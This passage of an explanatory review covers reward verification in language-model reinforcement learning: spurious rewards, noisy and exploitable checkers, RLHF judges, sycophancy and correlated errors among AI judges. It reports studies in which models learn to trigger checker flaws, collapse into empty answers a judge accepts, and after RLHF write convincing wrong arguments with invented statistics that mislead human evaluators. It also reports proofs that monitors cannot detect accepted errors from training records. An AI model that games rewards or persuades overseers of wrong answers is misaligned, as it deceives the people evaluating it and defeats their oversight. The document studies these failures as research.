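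Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of 0.896. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.502.

J matters because reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average. With a perfect key, the model that answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.30 has an average reward of 0.30, so "Canberra" scores 0.70 above average and any wrong city 0.30 below. With the language-model verifier's error rates, a right answer gets 0.838 on average and a wrong one 0.336, which makes the overall average 0.487. "Canberra" now scores 0.351 above average and a wrong city 0.151 below. Both differences are 0.502 times what they were with the perfect key. The false positives raise every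 reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes that increase, leaving only the gap between right and wrong answers, which is J.

The scaling is exact when the program only subtracts the average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, and some of the worst failures happen when that assumption is false.

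Two judges with a J of zero can affect training differently. If a judge approves everything, all the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. A judge that flips a coin gives unequal rewards, so GRPO updates the model in random directions that should cancel out over time.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

They did not cancel out in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

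| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The model's most common answer, on questions where that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin flip has a J of zero, and the incorrect labels have a negative J because they reward some wrong answers and no right ones. Both still produced most of the gain that true rewards did. Randomly rewarding 70% of answers worked, and so did rewarding one in a thousand, though the speed varied. Never rewarding any answer changed nothing, as the formula predicts.

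Models from other families, Llama3 and OLMo2, gained little or nothing from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score on that exam by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right much more often when it wrote code than when it reasoned in words. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

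With true rewards, the model used code more at first and then less, as it became better at reasoning in words. So it seems to have learned something from the true reward that it did not learn from the random one, even though the headline gains were similar.

The low starting score also makes the gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has improved should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the experiment, cites 64.3% for the untrained model, compared with the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues used. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

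### Three explanations for the gains

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One explanation is clipping, which often stops a batch of answers from moving a token's probability by more than 20% in either direction. Once the probability passes that limit, clipping removes rewards or penalties that would move it further but keeps those that would move it back, so the effects of random rewards no longer cancel out.

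Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the effect with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.50 has limits of 0.40 and 0.60, and training can reach either. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The remaining updates can therefore raise this token's probability but never lower it. Over time, training strengthens whatever the model already strongly prefers, such as writing code.

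When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, code use and accuracy did not rise in the same way over 650 steps, although unclipped runs with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The 2026 revision of their paper attributes the gains to clipping. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that unclipped runs often improved and clipped runs could decline. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Clipping could still matter, because the rest of the update points in random directions, while a small steady bias could add up. The gains without clipping are harder to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' explanation.

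Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data (contamination), and random rewards help the model recall answers it has memorised. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

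To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained the model on some of them. The model improved steadily only with true rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recall inside the network. As Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few of Qwen's middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting certain neurons there. Scores on the uncontaminated test also improved slightly. The improvement came on the same questions under true, incorrect and random rewards, which suggests that the model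 had learned to set out its answers better.

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, which is the strength of the model. If most of a model's answers are right, a reward assigned by coin flip goes to few mistakes. They measure the damage as the advantage that right answers lose when this reward replaces a true one. With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are right, and less of it comes from rewarding mistakes when fourteen are right. But the expected damage is also 1.75 if only two are right, and in every case it equals the whole advantage a true reward would have given. The calculation can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

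Their experiments are better evidence. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards, before the run broke down, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains, so contamination is not enough to produce the effect. Contamination may still contribute, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama's base model and DeepSeek R1 both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

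### The same answers and coin flips, given to two models

Mao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it produces. They used two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to train it on more carefully selected text. They collected answers from each version to newly generated arithmetic problems, assigned random rewards to the answers, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards.

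| Who wrote the answers | Mean gain of earlier version (points) | Mean gain of later version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more in both cases, so the quality of the rewarded answers can't be the whole explanation. Memorisation can't be either, because the test problems were new. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised one model's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that the prompt can draw out an ability the model already has, and that random updates sometimes make that ability easier to use.

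The average is a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve than those best results, because picking out the best run requires an answer key. Across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from the later stage of training, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. At the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3.

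Mao and colleagues also prove that a random reward gives the model no information about which answers are right. Replacing the answer key with a different one would not change a training run with the same coin flips, because the run never uses the key. The proof holds whichever explanation of the gains is correct.

An improvement during reinforcement learning therefore does not show that the reward could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Low scores from a coin flip resemble rejections because they are given to the model's own answers and change its weights, but they would have been just as low if the answers had been right. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends using such rewards as a control when testing new training methods.

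### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues kept the correct answer key but split the reward in two. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers, each rewarded with +1, and another only on its wrong answers, each given −1. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
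|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Only penalising wrong answers worked almost as well as using both penalties and rewards when the model had one attempt, and better when it had many. Only rewarding right answers improved the first attempt, but the model solved fewer problems over 256 attempts than before training. It had become more reliable on some problems by no longer using approaches that would have solved others.

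The update rule explains how this can happen. Suppose a problem has two equally good first steps, A and B, and one bad one, C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. If the model draws A and gets a reward of +1, the push on the three logits is (+0.70, −0.20, −0.50), which lowers B even though it is as good as A. If it draws C and gets a reward of −1, the push is (+0.30, +0.20, −0.50), which raises both good steps in proportion to their probabilities.

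Over many fresh draws the difference disappears, as it did between filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE, and both methods average (+0.15, +0.10, −0.25). But real training uses only a few draws, so if A happens to come up more often than B, rewards strengthen A at B's expense, and A then comes up even more often. Penalties for C don't favour whichever good step the model happened to try.

Zhu and colleagues point out two other benefits of penalties. When a wrong answer contains a word the model was nearly certain of, such as an ordinary piece of grammar, the penalty barely changes that word's probability. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it also stop, whereas rewards keep pushing the model towards answers it already gives. They also trained a model with both penalties and rewards, but with the rewards at a tenth of their usual weight. It solved 76.6% of MATH problems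 in one attempt and 56.7% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts.

The choice of model is a weakness of the study. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved when coin flips decided its rewards, and the 3.9 points it gained on the 2025 AIME from penalties are within the range that Shao and colleagues got on that test without true rewards. The results for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, are more informative. Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer without its usual long reasoning. Training on failures brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it reaches with that reasoning, but training on successes did not improve it.

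### Random errors in the reward

If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random share of answers, J falls by twice that share, to 0.2 when 40% of verdicts are wrong and to zero when 50% are. Rad and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, predict that a model learns more slowly as J falls, drifts in no particular direction when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments with code generation matched these predictions, but the type of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

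Models can learn despite a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and right ones didn't. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct, but it learned nothing when the rewards for half the questions were reversed.

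The starting score of 4.82% exaggerates the improvement. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% before this training, so much of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in a form the checker could read. Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 30% of questions, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

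The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the verdicts on whole groups of answers had little effect at rates up to 15%, but reversing 10% of verdicts one at a time lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalised drift from the starting model, so slower learning led to a lower final score.

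Errors in an answer key are usually less random than this. Zhu and Kang corrupted an answer key with mistakes that the model tended to make. The loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Rechecking the labels helped, but a mathematical correction for random noise didn't, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

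A rare error can do more harm than a common one. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. The checker's J is 0.99, better than that of the rule-based checker on MATH-500. But if the model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is about 0.70, while an answer with the word always earns 1, about 0.30 above average. Training therefore reinforces every use of the word, whether or not the answer is right.

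As the word spreads through the model's answers, the false positive rate climbs from 1% towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Eventually every answer earns the same reward, right or wrong. A checker that errs at random on 30% of verdicts starts with a much worse J of 0.4, but its J stays there whatever the model writes, because the model can't learn to cause random errors.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer with a certain feature, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different feature, it levelled off at 64.3%. A third feature was rewarded only half the time, and the model never came to rely on it because it gained too little over solving the problem. The harm depended on how much reward the feature earned and how often the model already produced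 it.

Errors that nobody planted have the same effect. When Li and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who studied Othello) trained a model against a language-model judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Occasional access to a reliable checker helps only a little. In the arithmetic tasks, using one at every tenth step let training recover from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step, and the model still kept producing the feature.

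Some false positives stay harmless because the model can't exploit them. In one experiment, incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20 points, and the errors did not become more common over 800 steps.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is fairly consistent but narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, and several important results depend on a single run.

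### What the training record cannot reveal

A developer watching such a run would see the reward rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of a model's answers at first, and 10% of those are wrong, so the model is right 54% of the time. If it later accepts 80%, but 40% of those are wrong, the reward has risen by 20 percentage points while the share of right answers has fallen to 48%.

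They identify two forces that decide whether wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones. The first always pushes that share up, and it gets stronger as wrong answers become more common, because they then account for more of the reward. The second depends on what the answers have in common. It also pushes the share up if the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones raise the likelihood of accepted wrong answers even more. If those changes favour the right answers instead, the second force can outweigh the first, and the share of wrong answers then falls.

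Moya and colleagues then prove that no method can reliably detect the accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and weight. Their argument resembles Mao and colleagues' proof about coin flips. If the checker gives the same verdicts when some accepted answers are wrong as it would if they were all right, training produces the same record in both cases, and any alarm based on that record would go off equally often. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

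The proof applies to a monitor whose only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts, so it doesn't cover a mathematician who reads the accepted answers and can work out which ones are wrong. Moya and colleagues use this kind of outside knowledge in their remedy. An auditor labels a sample of the accepted answers as right or wrong, and training uses those labels to correct its updates. In their tests, including one with a language model, auditing part of the answers reduced the accepted errors and raised the share of right answers. The remedy works only if the correction from the audits is stronger than the effect of the flawed reward.

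## Measurements of human and AI judges

The audits that Moya and colleagues propose work only if the auditor can tell which accepted answers are wrong. RLHF and RLAIF depend on the same ability throughout training because they have no answer key. Instead, a person or a language model scores the output. Either judge can reject an output by giving it a low score, but the score depends on what the judge detects and favors. Researchers can measure how closely these scores match correctness by giving judges outputs for which a reliable answer already exists.

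### People who approve of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such measurements before and after RLHF for two models of about 7 billion weights each. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. People working without time limits had already determined the right answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

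The training reward imitated human judgement. For the questions, the researchers used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and, in a separate run, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

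They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
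|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' outputs were correct hardly more often than before. With the reward model trained on similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

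According to the evaluators' comments, before RLHF the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

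Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which required the right answer to a question or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the other reward. On the questions, the true reward did not encourage the model to argue well, and evaluators more often said they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Both rewards could penalize the model's output, so the results differed because of what each reward measured.

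These were small models, and the evaluators had little time. The reward for programs came from a short test suite, not from people, although its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The same problem can therefore arise with any judge, human or automated, that checks only the easy cases, since a model can learn to pass just those.

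### How RLHF amplifies sycophancy

Raters may also know the truth and still prefer an answer that agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

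Suppose a user mistakenly says that Sydney is Australia's capital. Some of the starting model's possible replies agree and others correct the user. Training makes agreement more likely exactly when the average of e^(k × reward) is higher for the agreeing replies than for the corrections, with each reply weighted by its probability under the starting model. Here k measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

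Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for agreement is then higher than the reward for correction by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. After training, the model agrees 39% of the time with k = 1 and 76% of the time with k = 5. If raters had instead preferred corrections in 60% of comparisons, agreement would have fallen to 22% with k = 1.

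The change also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the user. A model that agrees 1% of the time would reach 1.5% with k = 1 and 7% with k = 5. The change is proportional to the product of its starting probabilities of agreeing and of correcting, so it is small when the model already corrects the user almost every time.

Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing replies is charming enough to get 5 and the rest get 0. The agreeing replies average 0.5, so with k = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With k = 1 it rises to 71% instead, because the exponential gives the few charming replies much more weight.

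The bias in the raters' choices can also be defined exactly, as the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply. When the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it gives agreement a higher average reward if and only if this number is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons even when the number is negative. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth because it is exceptionally clear, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds are still slightly negative, so the learned reward is higher on average for correction.

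Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources of the bias. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that if the second source is important, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as users do when they click a thumbs-up. They did not test this.

They did test whether public reward models score agreement above correction. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The answers were generated to agree or correct on instruction, so the exact percentage may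 differ for replies a model would give on its own. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so a developer who looks only at the overall average could miss the prompts where agreement scores higher. The mechanism may also have contributed to the GPT-4o incident of 2025, in which an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with a 60% preference for agreement, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false and can't learn this from the raters' preferences. The developer also needs a detector of agreement that the model can't learn to evade.

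### Is it easier to say what is wrong?

If raters are poor at choosing the better answer, perhaps developers should ask them only what is wrong with each answer, as *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues. The Latin phrase refers to improving something by removing what is bad. To decide which answer is better, a rater has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking. Reducing all of this to one choice loses information, and agreement with the user is an easy substitute for quality. According to Cheng, a person can check errors one by one, and they remain errors in every context.

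Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. Cheng also argues that prohibitions accumulate. Each one permanently rules out some answers, so after enough of them almost every remaining answer should be acceptable. Preferences don't accumulate like this, because a rater's choice between two answers may change with the context. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone are hard to specify through prohibitions, and would keep preference learning for them.

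The paper reports no experiments of its own. It relies partly on a finding by Zhu and colleagues that training on failures alone worked nearly as well as training on both failures and successes. An answer key identified those failures, so the result supports using penalties once somebody knows what is wrong, but it isn't evidence that people can find the errors.

The study by Wen and colleagues is a better test of that, because its evaluators judged only whether an output was correct and earned more for correct verdicts. Even before RLHF, they accepted 29.6% of wrong programs and more than 40% of wrong answers. They weren't asked to rank outputs, so the study can't show whether people are better at ranking or at judging correctness. It is evidence against the idea that errors stay easy to check, because training removed the faults that evaluators usually looked for, such as programs that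 crash on unusual inputs, and left faults that they missed.

The theory of sycophancy suggests that asking raters to look for errors can reduce their bias towards pleasant answers, but can't supply knowledge they lack. For example, a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but likes a friendlier reply that says "Sydney" may reject that reply when asked to look for errors. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital will report "Canberra" as the error.

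The argument about accumulating prohibitions is weaker. A model that learned only from prohibitions might learn to give empty answers, which contain no false statements and break few rules. Prohibitions can also conflict. For example, rules against withholding safety information and against explaining how to make toxic gas may together forbid every useful reply to someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

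In a direct test, some people would rank answers with known errors and others would list the faults in them, and researchers would compare how often each group favoured the correct answer. Some of the errors would need to be ones a model had learned to make convincing, since Cheng's view is easiest to support with obvious mistakes.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaces part of the human judgement with written principles. The model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers, and its preferences help to train a reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. Cheng presents the method as a success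 for negative rules, but its results can't isolate the effect of asking what is wrong, because the method also uses human preferences and judgements of which answer is better.

A principle can state that truth is the goal, for example by forbidding false claims, but the verdict still depends on what the judge takes to be true.

Lee and colleagues describe how ordinary RLAIF obtains preferences from a language model judge. The judge's prompt contains instructions, the text to respond to and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. A program reads the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as its next token and rescales them to add up to one. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, the program repeats this with the answers swapped and averages the results. If the judge gives an answer 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the final preference for that answer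 is 0.6. A reward model then learns from these preferences as it would from human ones. The judge may also write out its reasoning before choosing, which raised its agreement with human raters on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%.

The researchers also tried a direct version without a reward model. The judge rates a single answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each.

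The best argument for AI judges is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 when it answers directly may still choose it over "Sydney" when it is given both answers and can reason about them. Training can then make the model's direct answers more like the choices it makes after reasoning, so on this view a judge can improve a policy without having more knowledge than the policy has.

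Experiments by Lee and colleagues on Google's PaLM 2 models, first released in 2023, support this. In their main comparison, a large model judged the outputs of a much smaller one, which was then trained on those judgments. People preferred its summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a difference within the margin of error. In a separate dialogue task, people rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76% after RLHF and 64% before either. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

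When the judge was no larger than the policy, people still preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time, even though that judge agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of summary pairs (guessing would give 50%). In the direct version, the same model was both the judge and the starting policy for helpful dialogue, and people preferred the trained version's replies 66% of the time.

So a weak judge can provide a useful signal, as the experiments with noisy rewards suggest. But success here meant human preference, so the training may have made the summaries more accurate or only more appealing. The researchers found cases where the model trained with RLHF invented details that the RLAIF model did not, such as the age of a post's author, but a blind comparison of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

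### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge can be better than chance overall and still fail on the questions where the policy needs correcting. If both treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, the judge marks "Sydney" correct and "Canberra" incorrect, so Youden's J on that question is −1 however good the judge is on others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Some overlap above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are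 more tempting than others to anyone. But the overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their makers and designs differed.

The researchers then used one model's answers to mark the others. Such a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own, and underrates more accurate ones, because it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of questions, the judge is wrong on half of those, and they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The judge then accepts a wrong answer on 9% of all questions.

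The same bias appears when judges mark free-text answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges without an answer key marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). Every judge favoured models whose answers resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

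Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This similarity affects training as well as marking. In 12 pairings, they had a weaker model label the training data for a stronger one, and the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. A supervisor that is less accurate than its student can still be useful if it is right about some things the student gets wrong.

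A developer might hope to escape shared errors by using a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority of 100 human annotators set the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

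effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

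Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it slightly helped a single judge. The most closely correlated judges came from different companies. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. On a task closer to RLHF, choosing the better of two answers, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

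Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of language task. This comparison favors people because the majority answer of the same annotators is treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them share isn't counted as an error. The items were also chosen to include many on which people disagree, but the AI judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of annotators gave the same label.

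More recent models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. All the judges applied the same written criteria to essays, chat replies and chemistry answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

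On every set of criteria with graded levels, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Some of this gap may come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, in which case the judges were applying a different standard more than making mistakes. Either way, a model trained on their feedback would learn the judges' standard. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors, so referring uncertain cases to them did little to improve accuracy.

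### What agreement between two models can hide

Developers often treat agreement between a model and its checker as a sign that the output is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same claims. They call it false agreement when both accept a claim that is false. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

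false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

Calculating any of this requires labels showing which claims are false. If both models accept "Sydney is the capital of Australia", they agree just as they would if the claim were true. No statistic based on the verdicts alone can distinguish shared errors from correct agreement, for the same reason that Moya and colleagues could not use a training record to rule out accepted errors.

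Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, for example "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Anyone can detect this without knowing which claim is true. The share of pairs where this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

In their worked example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those they also accept the true claim, so the test reveals a shared error in 6% of pairs. In the other 4 they accept the false claim and reject the true one. These judgments are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

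The researchers tried the test on 15 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights. On three of the datasets, they found that 8% to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. Without labels, the test could guarantee only that at least 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual and numerical statements, less than 3% of the claims both models accepted were false. The models judged fixed claims without reasoning first, and the researchers think errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another wrote.

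The test would make a poor training reward. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently would stop contradicting itself, whether or not it learned which claims were true. The researchers saw this in probes trained on both claims of each pair. The probes' remaining errors were often consistent, so the test couldn't detect them.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because a change of family affects only the correlation term in the formula, and a less accurate partner raises the rest. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written verdicts reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely by improving accuracy. A developer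 with some labelled data is therefore better off measuring each judge's accuracy than choosing one by its maker.

### Target, independence and drift

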